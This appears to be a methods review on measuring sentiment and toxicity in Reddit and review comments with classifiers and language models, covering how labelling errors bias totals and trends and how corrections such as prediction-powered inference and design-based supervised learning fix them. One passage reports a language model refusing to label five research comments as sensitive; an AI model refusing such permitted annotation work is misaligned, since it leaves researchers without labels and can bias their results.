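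Some comments will probably divide even well-informed readers. Nakamura and colleagues warn against a rule that puts all such comments in one class, because it can raise agreement while making the labels less valid. They propose reporting a range instead. If 50 of 200 comments are clearly negative and another 20 could reasonably be either negative or neutral, the negative share is between 25% (counting none of the 20) and 35% (counting all of them). If the range is too wide to answer the research question, the researcher needs clearer rules or a more specific question, because coding more comments of the same kind would not narrow the range.

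## How labelling errors change totals and comparisons, and how to correct them

Researchers usually publish totals, such as the share of comments that are negative, rather than labels for individual comments. Once they have used human coding to measure how often a model makes each kind of error, they can use simple algebra to calculate how those errors change the total. In some cases, they can also work backwards to the true figure.

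### From the true share to the reported share

Let π be the true share of negative comments in a forum. The model labels a fraction *r* of them negative, which is its recall. It also labels a fraction *f* of all other comments negative, which is its false-positive rate. The negative share it reports is therefore:

$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Suppose that *r* is 0.60 and *f* is 0.05. In a forum where 20% of comments are negative, the model correctly labels 0.60 × 20 = 12% of all comments as negative and wrongly labels another 0.05 × 80 = 4% as negative, so it reports 16%. In a forum where 30% are negative, it reports 18 + 3.5 = 21.5%. Both figures are too low, and the gap between the forums has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 5.5. If the error rates are the same in both forums, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *r* − *f*, which is 0.55 here.

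The two kinds of error cancel out only if the true share of negative comments is *f* ÷ (1 − *r* + *f*), or 11% for this model. The model overstates the share in forums where it is below 11% and understates it in forums where it is higher.

With three labels, the reported share of label *j* adds up contributions from every true class:

$$q_j = \sum_i \pi_i\, m_{ij}$$

Here π*ᵢ* is the true share of class *i*, and *mᵢⱼ* is the fraction of that class that the model labels *j*. In the invented confusion matrix for 200 comments, the model labels 75% of negative comments, 30% of neutral ones and 12.5% of positive ones as negative. With these rates, two forums that both have 20% negative comments can get different totals. The model labels about 37% of comments negative in a forum with 70% neutral and 10% positive comments, but 28.5% in a forum with 20% neutral and 60% positive comments. The error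 rates are the same in both forums, but a neutral comment is more likely than a positive one to be labelled negative, and the first forum has many more neutral comments.

### Differential error

Suppose two forums have the same share of negative comments, but the model wrongly labels more comments as negative in one of them, perhaps because people there joke about disasters.

| | Forum A | Forum B |
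|---|---|---|
| True negative share | 20% | 20% |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Negative comments found | 12 points | 12 points |
| False positives | 4 points | 9.6 points |
| **Reported negative share** | **16%** | **21.6%** |

The model reports a gap of 5.6 points where there is no real difference. This is almost the same as the 5.5 points it reported for a real difference of 10, so a researcher who sees only the reported shares can't tell the two situations apart. Unequal error rates can also hide a real difference. For example, Forum B would look the same as a forum with 30% negative comments and a false-positive rate of 0.05, for which the model reports 21.5%.

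This is differential error, meaning classification error whose rate differs between the groups, periods or thread positions being compared. Collecting more comments does not reduce it. With 100,000 comments from each forum, the sampling margin of error would be about 0.3 points, and the false gap would be highly statistically significant.

Labelling errors on Reddit can differ between communities and over time for many reasons. In-jokes may cause errors only in the subreddit that uses them, and new slang may cause errors only in later years. Short replies such as "Thanks" and "lol" can make a thread look more positive, and they are more common in some communities than in others.

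A researcher can at least calculate how large a difference in error rates would be needed to produce the observed gap between two forums. If both forums have the same true share of negative comments, π, and the same recall, the false gap is (1 − π) times the difference in false-positive rates. With 20% negative comments, a 7-point difference in false-positive rates produces a gap of 5.6 points. A 30-point gap would require a difference of 37.5 points, which is much less plausible.

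### Three tools on the same Reddit posts

Totals also depend on which classifier a researcher uses. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, which introduces a collection of Reddit posts about social groups, compares three sentiment tools on the same 60,551 posts. TextBlob, which uses a word list developed on movie reviews, labelled 20.3% of them negative. VADER labelled 35.1% negative, and Stanza, a neural network that labels each sentence, 64.0%. None of these tools is Twitter-RoBERTa, and the comparison has no human sentiment labels, so it doesn't show which figure is closest to the truth.

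The ISAAC team adjusted for each tool's baseline, but agreement improved only slightly. The tools therefore differ in more than how negative a post must be before they label it negative. They also rank posts differently by negativity, which moving the cutoffs cannot correct, and they may rank communities differently too. The team adds that a tool may learn from its training data to associate a social group with hostile language, so an apparent difference in how people talk about two groups could come from the tool.

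One response is to average the outputs of several tools, as the ISAAC team does with three. The average had a moderate reliability of 0.63, where 1 is perfect. But averaging reduces only the errors that the tools don't share.

The team also compared the average sentiment of posts about sexuality with Gallup's polls on same-sex marriage. The yearly figures from 2007 to 2023 had a correlation of 0.71, but the year-to-year changes had a correlation of −0.08 (interval −0.55 to 0.43). Two series that both rise over 17 years will usually correlate, even if they are largely unrelated. The comparison is therefore some evidence that the long-term trend in sentiment is real, but not that a rise or fall in a single year is.

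### Working backwards from the reported share

If *r* and *f* are known, rearranging the first formula gives the true share:

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

*What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) reports enough numbers to try this with the newer Twitter-RoBERTa. Two people labelled 279 reviews of chatbot apps with very high agreement (kappa 0.89). The model matched their final labels on 75.3% of the reviews.

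The model labelled 89 of the reviews neutral, and the people labelled 41 neutral. F1 for that class is twice the number of correct neutral labels divided by the sum of those two counts. It was 0.539, so about 35 of the model's neutral labels were correct. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| Human label | Model: neutral | Model: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35 | 6 | 41 |
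| Other | 54 | 184 | 238 |
| **Total** | 89 | 190 | 279 |

Recall for the neutral class is 35 ÷ 41 = 0.854, and the false-neutral rate is 54 ÷ 238 = 0.227. If the model labels 40% of another collection neutral and makes errors at the same rates there, the corrected neutral share is (0.40 − 0.227) ÷ (0.854 − 0.227), or about 28%.

That figure is quite uncertain, because the recall comes from only 41 neutral reviews. Allowing for chance in both error rates gives a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 35%. The interval widens as *r* and *f* get closer, because the formula divides by their difference. If they are equal, the model's labels contain no information about the true share, so no correction is possible.

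The correction also fails if the error rates come from a sample that doesn't represent the collection. For example, the model labelled 9.4% of the study's 17,012 reviews neutral. Putting 0.094 into the formula gives −21%, which is impossible.

The reason is that the team aimed to code roughly equal numbers of negative, neutral and positive reviews. Judging from the scores, the model had labelled about 95 of the final 279 reviews negative, 89 neutral and 95 positive. The sample therefore has far too many reviews that the model labels neutral, which inflates both its recall for neutral reviews and its false-neutral rate.

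In a sample like this, the share of each model label that is right carries over better. People called 35 of the 89 reviews labelled neutral neutral, and 6 of the other 190. Applying these fractions to the model's labels for the whole collection gives 0.094 × 35/89 + 0.906 × 6/190, or between 6% and 7% neutral. The same method puts the negative share between 37% and 39%, depending on how the remaining errors fall, so the published 37.9% holds up well. (These figures ignore the fact that the sample also took equal numbers of reviews from each app.)

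The study's comparison between apps is also fairly reliable. The model labelled 47.7% of reviews of Claude negative, compared with 25.3% for Microsoft Copilot. If 35% of reviews were really negative for both apps, and the model had the same recall for both, its false-positive rates would have to differ by about 34 percentage points. Such a large difference is unlikely, because nearly 90% of the model's negative labels in the coded sample were correct.

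Correcting for labelling errors doesn't fix other problems with a total, such as an unrepresentative sample. The team removed reviews of fewer than ten words, which were 66% of the English ones. The removed reviews averaged 4.41 stars and the rest 3.54, so even a perfect classifier would have overstated how negative the app's reviewers were as a whole.

### Trends within a thread

Researchers also ask whether comments become more negative over time or deeper in a thread. Labelling errors that vary with time or depth can create a false trend. The best worked example is Yue's comparison of language models with crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments.

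According to the crowd's labels, the share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply. According to Claude Haiku's labels, it rose by 0.93 points. Yue proves that any reported trend of this kind has three parts:

$$\text{reported trend} = (r-f)\times\text{true trend} + S_{FP} + S_{TP}$$

The first term is the true trend, shrunk by the same factor, *r* − *f*, as the gap between two forums. *S*ꜰᴘ is the trend added when the false positive rate changes with depth, and *S*ᴛᴘ is the trend added when the share of toxic comments that the model finds changes with depth. If both rates are the same at every depth, *S*ꜰᴘ and *S*ᴛᴘ are zero on average, and the model's errors only make the true trend look weaker.

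For Haiku, Yue's figures imply that *r* − *f* is about 0.46, which shrinks the true trend to about −0.06 points per level. Adding about 0.95 from false positives and about 0.04 from the toxic comments that Haiku finds gives the reported rise of 0.93. Nearly all of that rise is differential error.

The false positives come mostly from second-person words. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". It flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. Such words appear in 23% of the non-toxic comments that start a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down, because people deep in a thread are usually talking to each other.

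Yue then rewrote every "you" in a sample of threads in the third person and had Haiku label the comments again. Two thirds of the false rise disappeared, which is good evidence that the word itself causes much of it.

### Why kappa does not reveal the problem

In an example from Yue, 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6. A model finds 80% of the toxic comments, and its false-positive rate is 5% at the top of a thread and rises by one percentage point per level. The model's labels therefore show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level, even though its kappa is a respectable 0.58.

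Kappa can't detect this because it depends only on the totals in the confusion matrix. Moving a false positive from the top of a thread to the bottom changes the trend but leaves every total unchanged. Yue calculated that if a model has a kappa of 0.9 and flags as many of the news comments as the crowd did, its trend could be anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level. At a kappa of 0.5, the range is −3.02 to +7.12.

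These are extreme cases in which the errors fall in the worst possible places. In practice, models with higher kappa usually distorted the trend less, and those with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed its direction. But kappa was a poor guide for choosing between similar models. Yue had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagged as many comments as the crowd did. Haiku's kappa was 0.31 and its trend was +0.23. Another language model, Gemma, had a lower kappa of 0.26, but its trend of −0.22 was much closer to the crowd's −0.16 on the same sample.

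Correcting for average error rates works for a single share but can double the error in a trend. Dividing Haiku's reported trend by *r* − *f* restores the true trend to full size, but it also enlarges the false part, so the corrected rise of 2.02 points per level is less accurate than the reported one.

A researcher can check for this by looking only at comments that coders did not label toxic. If the model flags a larger share of them at greater depths, its errors vary with depth. Among these comments, the share Haiku flagged rose by 1.02 points per level, compared with 0.01 for a single human rater.

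Yue's study is about toxicity and mainly about language models, so its numbers don't show how Twitter-RoBERTa labels sentiment. The ordinary classifiers it tested, which include a Cardiff NLP model for offensive language, did not produce the false rise. One of them, IMSYPP, instead produced a false fall of 0.81 points per level at its usual setting.

The algebra carries over to sentiment because it applies to any yes-or-no label, including "negative" and "not negative". An average of sentiment coded as −1, 0 and +1 is the share of positive comments minus the share of negative ones, so errors affect it in the same way. A researcher can run the same check by testing whether the model mislabels neutral and positive comments as negative more often deeper in a thread, or in later years. The finding by Ben chaabane and colleagues that Moltbook discussions become more neutral with depth would need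 such a check, since their classifier may label short or context-dependent replies neutral more often.

### Correcting a share with a random coded sample

Few researchers correct for labelling errors. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reviewed 48 studies that used machine learning to classify texts. Of these, 85% reported a measure such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results.

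The simplest method needs a random sample of comments that people have coded. The researcher averages the model's labels over the whole collection, then adds the average difference between human and model labels in the sample. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on policy evaluation, gives the formula in essentially this form:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)$$

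*N* is the number of comments in the collection, and *n* is the number in the coded sample. For each comment, *ŷ* is the model's label and *y* is the human label. Both labels are 1 for negative and 0 for anything else.

Suppose a model labels 42% of 100,000 comments negative, and the 200 comments in the invented confusion matrix are a random sample of them. In the sample, the model labelled 35 comments negative that the coders did not, and missed 15 that the coders labelled negative. It therefore overstated the negative share of the sample by (35 − 15) ÷ 200, or 10 percentage points, so the corrected share for all the comments is 42 − 10 = 32%.

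The coders labelled 30% of the sample negative, and the model's labels help check whether the sample is representative. The model labelled 40% of the sample negative, compared with 42% of the whole collection, so negative comments are probably somewhat underrepresented in the sample.

However, the model's own errors add noise. In this example, the correction has a wider margin of error than simply using the human labels.

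| Method | Negative share | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 42.0% | Meaningless, because it ignores labelling errors |
| Human labels alone | 30.0% | ±6.4 points |
| Basic correction | 32.0% | ±6.8 points |
| Correction with the model at 0.44 weight | 30.9% | ±5.6 points |

The last row follows the approach of *PPI++* (2023), which gives the model's labels a weight between 0 and 1. The researcher starts from the human share of 30% and adds part of the two-point difference between the collection and the sample. The best weight depends on how closely the model's labels follow the coders', and here it is 0.44. The result is as precise as about 256 human labels would be without the model, so applying a classifier with an accuracy of 0.665 to 100,000 comments improves precision about as much as coding 56 more comments.

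A more accurate classifier makes the corrected estimate more precise. If the model had made only ten errors in the sample, five in each direction, the basic correction would have a margin of error of about 3 points.

*PPI++* builds on *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which developed a method for estimating averages, quantiles and regression coefficients. The method's confidence intervals are valid however poor the model is, because the human labels measure its errors directly. But the human-labelled sample must represent the whole collection. A sample from one popular thread, or from last year, measures the errors in that thread or year rather than across the collection.

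The model must also not have been trained on the comments used to correct it, since it would make fewer errors on those than on the rest. For researchers with too few labels to set some aside for training, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a way to use the same labels for both training and correction. Such methods usually split the coded comments into groups and measure errors on each group using a model trained on the others. Zrnic and Candès found that their method gave more precise results than setting some labels aside for training.

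To compare two forums, the researcher needs a coded sample from each. In Forum A, the average correction would raise the model's 16% by 4 points, and in Forum B it would lower the model's 21.6% by 1.6 points. Both corrected shares are 20%, so the original 5.6-point gap came from labelling errors.

But such a comparison needs many labels. With 400 coded comments from each forum, the corrected gap would have a margin of error of about 5.3 points, compared with 5.5 for the human labels alone. That is still nearly as large as the false gap. A chart of monthly sentiment would need even more labels, because the errors may change from month to month and each month would need its own sample.

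*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts label a validation sample of typically 5% to 10% of the collection. This may be reasonable for a few thousand company documents, but a percentage is a poor guide for Reddit, where 5% of Oded's 2.7 million comments would be 135,000. The margin of error depends almost entirely on the number of coded comments, so a sample of 500 is about as informative for a collection of a million comments as for one of 50,000.

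### Correcting a regression

Many studies use sentiment labels in a regression, for example to test whether comments become more negative after a policy change, holding subreddit and thread depth constant. In a simple linear regression with one explanatory variable, random label errors only make the relationship look weaker, so they are often thought to be harmless. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that this does not generally hold for logistic regressions or those with several explanatory variables.

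One study tested Google's Perspective classifier on 448,000 news comments that people had labelled for toxicity. The classifier was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if it mentioned a racial or ethnic identity. In a regression that used Perspective's labels, the number of likes had a small negative relationship with toxicity, but there was no detectable relationship when the human labels were used.

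Design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), extends the basic correction to regressions. It gives every comment a corrected value:

$$\tilde y_i = \hat y_i + \frac{R_i}{p_i}(y_i-\hat y_i)$$

*Rᵢ* is 1 if people coded the comment and 0 otherwise, and *pᵢ* is the chance that the researcher would select it for coding. If the researcher selects 200 of 100,000 comments, *pᵢ* is 1 in 500. A coded comment that the model wrongly labelled negative gets a value of 1 + 500 × (0 − 1) = −499, and a coded negative comment that the model missed gets +500. All other comments keep the model's label.

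These values are not meaningful for single comments, but each coded error represents about 500 similar comments. In the example, 15 missed comments and 35 false positives lower the average from 0.42 to 0.32, as in the basic correction. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected values. If the model makes more errors deep in threads, the coded sample will contain more errors there too, so the correction also removes false trends on average. The full method reduces noise by first adjusting the model's labels with a second model fitted to the human labels.

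In tests on 18 social-science classification tasks, design-based supervised learning had low bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The main requirement is that the researcher knows every comment's chance of selection for coding and that this chance is never zero. The chances can differ, so a researcher can code more comments from a rare class or a small subreddit. The method is for labels that serve as the outcome of a regression, and the full collection must be available from the start.

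TeBlunthuis and colleagues take a different approach, which they call maximum likelihood adjustment. It includes an error model, which estimates from the coded comments how the classifier's label depends on the true label and other variables, such as the forum. Consider an uncoded comment in Forum B that the model labels negative. Either it is negative and the model found it, or it isn't and the model made a mistake. With the error rates for Forum B, the probability of that label is:

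$$0.60\,\pi + 0.12\,(1-\pi)$$

The software finds the values of π, the error rates and the regression coefficients that best fit all the labels together, using the human label wherever there is one. It doesn't select one explanation as the right one.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested this method in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 texts, 100 to 400 human labels and classifiers that were 72% to 74% accurate. It was the only one of four correction methods that worked in all four situations they studied. In these situations, the sentiment label was either the cause or the outcome, and its errors were either random or related to another variable. In one situation, the uncorrected regression gave a relationship in the wrong direction.

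They designed both the method and the simulations, and left prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning out of the comparison. Their method also depends on a correct error model. If the classifier makes more mistakes deep in threads but the error model accounts only for the forum, the false trend with depth will remain. Methods based on random sampling don't have this weakness, although a correct error model can make better use of the same labels.

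They advise first checking whether the human-coded sample is enough to answer the question, in which case the researcher doesn't need a classifier. If it isn't, the researcher can use the same labels to check whether the model's errors differ between groups, for instance by testing whether the forum helps predict the model's label once the human label is known. They also recommend publishing both the uncorrected and corrected results.

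### Choosing which comments to code

A random sample may contain few of the comments that matter most for a particular result. For example, a trend with depth is estimated mostly from comments near the top of a thread and far down it, because comments at average depth provide almost no information about the trend. Yue's method, Threadsafe, accounts for this when choosing comments for human coding.

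It starts by having people code a small pilot sample, a tenth of the total budget. A statistical model then learns to predict the human labels from the classifier's scores and each comment's place in the thread. Threadsafe selects further comments in four waves and updates the model after each. A comment's chance of selection is roughly proportional to:

$$|w_i|\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here *wᵢ* is the comment's influence on the trend, and *pᵢ* is now the predicted probability that people would call it toxic. A comment with an influence of 3 and a probability of 0.5 scores 1.5, while one with an influence of 1 and a probability of 0.02 scores 0.14, so the second is about eleven times less likely to be chosen. Threadsafe also selects some comments at random, in case the predictions are badly wrong. It then weights each coded comment by one over its chance of selection, as in design-based supervised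 learning, so that the targeted sampling doesn't bias the result.

Yue tested this on seven collections in which every comment already had a human label. With 1,000 to 8,000 labelled comments, Threadsafe's intervals for trends were typically 25% narrower than those from design-based supervised learning. Narrowing them as much with a random sample would take about 1.8 times as many labels.

Threadsafe was also more dependable than *PPI++* with few labels. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. With 250 labels, the intervals from *PPI++* did so 89% of the time on average and 55% in the worst case, mostly because a small random sample missed the short threads that some results depended on. Threadsafe's intervals contained the true value 95% of the time on average and 92% in the worst case.

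Measuring small trends takes many labels. On the news comments, the margin of error for the trend with depth was typically 1.34 points per level with 250 labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels were therefore enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93, but 8,000 were too few to distinguish the crowd's fall of 0.12 from no trend.

Studies of whether negative comments provoke negative replies compare pairs of comments, so they need a different sample, in which coders label both the parent and the reply in each selected pair. If coders label only one comment per thread, their labels can't show whether a parent and its reply are both negative, and no statistical method can recover this without further assumptions. In Yue's tests on news comments, it usually took at least 8,000 labels to detect a language model's or classifier's error in this kind of result.

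Yue developed and tested Threadsafe on English text collections labelled for toxicity, abuse, hate speech and similar categories, not sentiment. Yue also used these collections in choosing some of its settings, so it may perform slightly worse on new data. The underlying sampling principle is older and does not depend on the type of label.

### Errors in the human labels

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so if coders make mistakes or apply a doubtful standard, the correction still moves the total towards their labels. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) is about this problem.

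Random differences between coders mainly make an estimated share less certain. In Yue's simulations, intervals were 1.53 times as wide with one randomly chosen rater per comment as with fixed labels, and 1.16 times as wide with the majority label from three raters. However, using three raters takes three times as much coding as using one.

Random errors in the label of either comment in a pair make the two comments look less related. In the news comments, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a non-toxic one when Yue used the majority label of all raters, but 1.63 times as likely with a single rater per comment. Coding more pairs would only measure the weaker relationship more precisely.

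A consistent difference in annotators' standards changes the estimated total. Correcting a model with the labels of Baral and colleagues' first annotator would give a neutral share near 29.5%, while using the second annotator's labels would give a share near 45%. With enough labels, both estimates would have a narrow margin of error.

The same applies if coders read replies without their parent comments, because the corrected total then describes only how the replies read in isolation.

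## Retrained models, language models and separate measures as alternatives

Statistical correction can fix errors in a total, but it doesn't change the labels on individual comments or turn a measure of tone into a measure of support or hostility. A researcher who needs better labels can retrain the classifier on comments from the forum, give a large language model written rules and the thread, or replace the sentiment scale with several separate measures. The table shows what each option does about four faults of a ready-made classifier.

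| Fault | Retraining on the forum | Language model with rules and thread | Separate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar text | Reduces it, for that forum | Often reduces it, but in-jokes need explaining | No effect |
| Mixed neutral class | Helps only if coders split the class | Helps only if the rules split the class | Separates information from lack of opinion |
| Missing context | Helps only if the input includes the parent | Supplies it, though the model may misuse it | No effect |
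| Label does not match the concept | Helps if the new labels do match | Helps if the rules define the concept | Repairs it |

### Retraining on the forum's own comments

To retrain a classifier, a researcher has people label some of the forum's comments and continues fine-tuning the model on them. Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, describe a typical procedure, using ordinary RoBERTa and 900 Reddit comments. They divided the comments into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They also held back 15% of each training set and stopped training once the score on those comments had not improved for two passes through the data. Stopping early matters because a model of this size can memorise a few hundred comments without learning anything that applies to others.

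*'A Little Bubble of Friends'* gives the most direct estimate of how much retraining improves a Cardiff model. The original model matched the annotators' majority label on 68.5% of 200 test comments from LGBTQ+ subreddits. After fine-tuning on 800 other comments, it matched on 79%, which is 21 more comments and a third fewer errors.

However, the retrained model's neutral class was still a mixture. It included "LOL", an angry comment telling someone not to bring up privilege, and the placeholders Reddit leaves for missing comments. Neutral comments in r/lgbt rose from 46% before the pandemic to 52.5% during it, and the team suggests that moderators may have been removing more hostile comments. Deleting the placeholders before classification would solve that part of the problem, but classifying the angry comment correctly would require a better model or a clearer definition of neutral.

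Retraining can help even if the old and new labels have the same names. Shvets trained a RoBERTa model on generated texts labelled with the 28 GoEmotions categories, and it scored an F1 of only 0.28 on the GoEmotions comments. Fine-tuning on that dataset raised the score to 0.55. Shvets attributes the gain to Reddit's style and topics, but the model may also have learned how the GoEmotions raters used each category.

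The number of labels needed varies. Eight hundred labeled comments were useful for the LGBTQ+ subreddits, but a random sample of that size may contain very few comments from a rare class. A researcher can train on 200, 400 and 800 comments in turn and see whether the score is still rising.

Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, had a much larger set of 5,024 labelled texts from r/Brexit, but only 225 were pro-Brexit. Eight crowd workers judged each text with the whole thread in view. The team continued BERT's pretraining on all 871,955 posts and comments in the subreddit so that the model could learn the subreddit's vocabulary, then fine-tuned it on the labelled texts.

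This model reached a macro F1 of 0.555, compared with 0.320 for the Twitter-trained classifier the team had used earlier. The old classifier used naive Bayes, a far simpler method, so some of the gain comes from the better type of model. BERTweet, which was pretrained on 850 million tweets, is a fairer comparison. It did worse than ordinary BERT after the same fine-tuning, so pretraining on tweets apparently did not help with this subreddit.

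The best model was 78.3% accurate, compared with 77.9% for labelling every text "neither". Its higher macro F1 shows that it found some of the partisan comments that opinion researchers need to find, but its labels are still far from dependable.

The paper also reports that the old classifier agreed with the crowd on only about 25% of comments, mainly because it overused neutral. That explanation can't be right for the published labels. If 78% of the texts are "neither" and the classifier matched only 25% overall, then at least 53% of all texts were "neither" but got a different label from the classifier. It could therefore have labeled at most 47% of the texts neutral, fewer than the 78% that belong in that class. The agreement figure may come from another sample.

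A model retrained on text from one platform may not work on another. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) tested models that detect appeals to moral values such as fairness and authority. For one value, a model trained on tweets had an F1 of 0.58 on other tweets and 0.08 on Reddit. The F1 of a model trained on Reddit fell less, from 0.56 on Reddit to 0.42 on Twitter.

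None of these studies trained a sentiment model on one subreddit and tested it on another. A researcher with labels from five subreddits can do this by training on four and testing on the fifth, then repeating the process with each of the others left out. The average drop in performance is a rough guide to the drop on a sixth subreddit, but results from software developers' forums suggest it could vary widely.

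### Giving a language model the codebook

A researcher can prompt a language model with the coders' written rules, the parent comment and the reply to label. This requires no labelled comments for training, but the researcher still needs some to test the model.

Li, Karampatakis and colleagues (2025), in *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health*, tested language models on 400 posts from two British online communities for people with asthma and other lung diseases. Five experts, including a family doctor, first labelled 400 other posts, discussed their disagreements and wrote a codebook with rules for implied and mixed sentiment. They then labelled the test posts independently, and the majority label became the standard. The models received the same rules, sometimes with a few labelled examples.

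The language models were right on 81% to 89% of posts, compared with 48% to 72% for three word-list tools, including VADER, and four versions of BioBERT, a model pretrained on medical text.

Most of the posts were positive, which makes the older tools look better than they were. The published recall figures imply that 52.5% of posts in the asthma sample and 68.5% in the other were positive. Labelling every post positive would therefore have matched or beaten several of the older tools, but none of the language models.

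The study is weaker evidence against retraining, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned BioBERT on tweets, including the SemEval collection used to train Twitter-RoBERTa, and never on posts from the two communities. They also did not report the language models' accuracy without the codebook, so the codebook's benefit is unknown. Some rows in their per-class results are identical when they should differ, such as VADER's figures for the two communities, so the overall accuracies are safer to use.

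Neutral was also the hardest class for the language models. In the second community, GPT-4.1 labelled 42 posts neutral, and the experts agreed with only 20 of those labels. All the language models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

### Sentiment as stance towards a chatbot

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, used a language model to study how Reddit users received new versions of ChatGPT, Claude and other AI systems. They defined sentiment as the user's stance towards the system, so a cheerful post about a chatbot's failure should count as negative. They prompted the model to use only explicit evidence and to treat announcements, questions, requests for help and jokes as neutral unless the user clearly expressed an opinion or reported a good or bad experience.

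Three people labelled 150 posts, with an alpha of 0.71. The team had chosen 50 posts for each label that a simpler prompt assigned, but the people called only 26 positive, along with 82 neutral and 42 negative. At least 24 of the simple prompt's 50 positive labels were therefore wrong. The final prompt did better:

| Label | Posts with this human label | Found by the model | Times the model used the label | Precision | Recall |
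|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 42 | 40 | 51 | 0.784 | 0.952 |
| Neutral | 82 | 61 | 65 | 0.938 | 0.744 |
| Positive | 26 | 22 | 34 | 0.647 | 0.846 |

When the model labelled a post neutral, people nearly always agreed, but it labelled a quarter of the neutral posts positive or negative. The published totals are 38% negative, 42% neutral and 20% positive. If each label is right as often in the full collection as in the test, the true figures are closer to 31% negative, 53% neutral and 16% positive. This correction is rough because the test posts were not a random sample. It supports the finding that negative posts are nearly twice as common as positive ones, but suggests that most posts were neutral.

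The definition fixes the mismatch between tone and stance, but the neutral class still contains plain information, unclear opinions and balanced praise and criticism. The study also covers only posts that start a thread, so it does not show how well the model would handle replies. The 150 test posts, spread over several companies and three years, are too few to show whether the model's error rates changed during that period.

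### Sensitivity to the prompt

Lee and colleagues found that their retrained RoBERTa model outperformed language models. Their 900 comments responded to three false claims, such as that one couple owns almost all the water in California. Annotators had labelled each comment as believing the claim, correcting it or doing neither. RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of seven models not trained on these comments.

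Although this looks like the opposite of the health-community result, the language models had much less information. They received labels such as "spreads misinformation" but no codebook. In the water topic, the annotators' definition of belief included outrage and hostility towards billionaires. RoBERTa could learn this from examples, but a language model was unlikely to infer it from a label.

With labels written for each topic, such as "outrage" and "endorse", Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the water comments rose from 0.38 to 0.65. Its average over the three topics was 0.57, 0.05 below RoBERTa's. The team wrote these labels after reading the annotated comments, so the scores may slightly overstate the improvement. Stronger language models have appeared since, and the study did not test any model with a full codebook. It shows that a few hundred labelled examples can teach a small model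 a convention that a short prompt leaves out.

Adding examples to a prompt can raise or lower accuracy. In the health communities, examples raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 83% to 86%. In Oded's test on comments about the Israel-Gaza war, GPT-4o mini was right on 83.6% of comments without examples, 80.0% with one and 81.1% with three. A prompt with carefully written instructions reached 87.0%. Researchers therefore need to try several prompts on one set of labelled comments and report the best prompt's score on another.

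### Cost, repeatability and changing models

Lee and colleagues paid an average of $3.11 per 1,000 comments for Sonnet, $1.32 for Haiku and $0.18 for Gemini Flash Lite 2.5. These prices cover two rounds of labelling and repeated calls, so one round should cost about half as much. One round for Oded's 2.7 million comments would cost roughly $4,200 with Sonnet and $240 with Gemini. Including a long codebook and several parent comments would raise the price, because providers charge by the amount of text.

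A cheaper language model may be good enough. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (Weitl-Harms and Hastings, 2026) found that GPT-4o mini performed about as well as larger models on product feedback at 94% lower cost. The study used only 106 sets of responses, each made up of adjectives a user chose and explained, so it is weak evidence about Reddit threads. Researchers can check at very little cost by testing a cheap and an expensive model on the same few hundred comments.

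Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 makes this less likely. The commercial tools in Lee and colleagues' study did not offer this setting, but repeated calls gave the same labels. Sonnet refused to label five of the 900 comments, which it classified as sensitive, so the team used an older version for those. Refusals were rare, but they could distort a study of hostility if they mostly affect the most abusive comments.

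Companies change and withdraw their language models, which is a bigger problem for long studies. An apparent rise in negative comments could come from a new model version. Researchers should save the exact model name, the prompt and every label. If they have to switch models, they can have the new one relabel some of the old comments to see how much the labels change.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues avoided this by running an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on their own machines. Anyone can keep a copy of such a model, but this one ran on two H200s, expensive data-centre chips that many research groups lack. A fixed model also keeps its faults, such as the over-flagging of "you" in Yue's toxicity study.

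### Measuring stance separately

Some researchers now measure stance, hostility and emotion separately instead of expecting one sentiment score to stand for all three. Oded's study shows how a small number of human labels can support a stance measure for millions of comments:

1. One person labelled 1,057 comments as pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined.
2. GPT-4o mini labelled about 38,000 more, using the prompt that had agreed best with the human labels.
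3. A small classifier learned from the language model's labels and then labelled all 2.7 million comments.

The language model had a weighted F1 (the average of each class's F1, weighted by class size) of 0.88 against the human labels, and the small classifier had 0.79. A small model trained on the human labels alone scored 0.72, though on a test set of only 106 comments. The language model's labels therefore seem to have helped, even though some were wrong.

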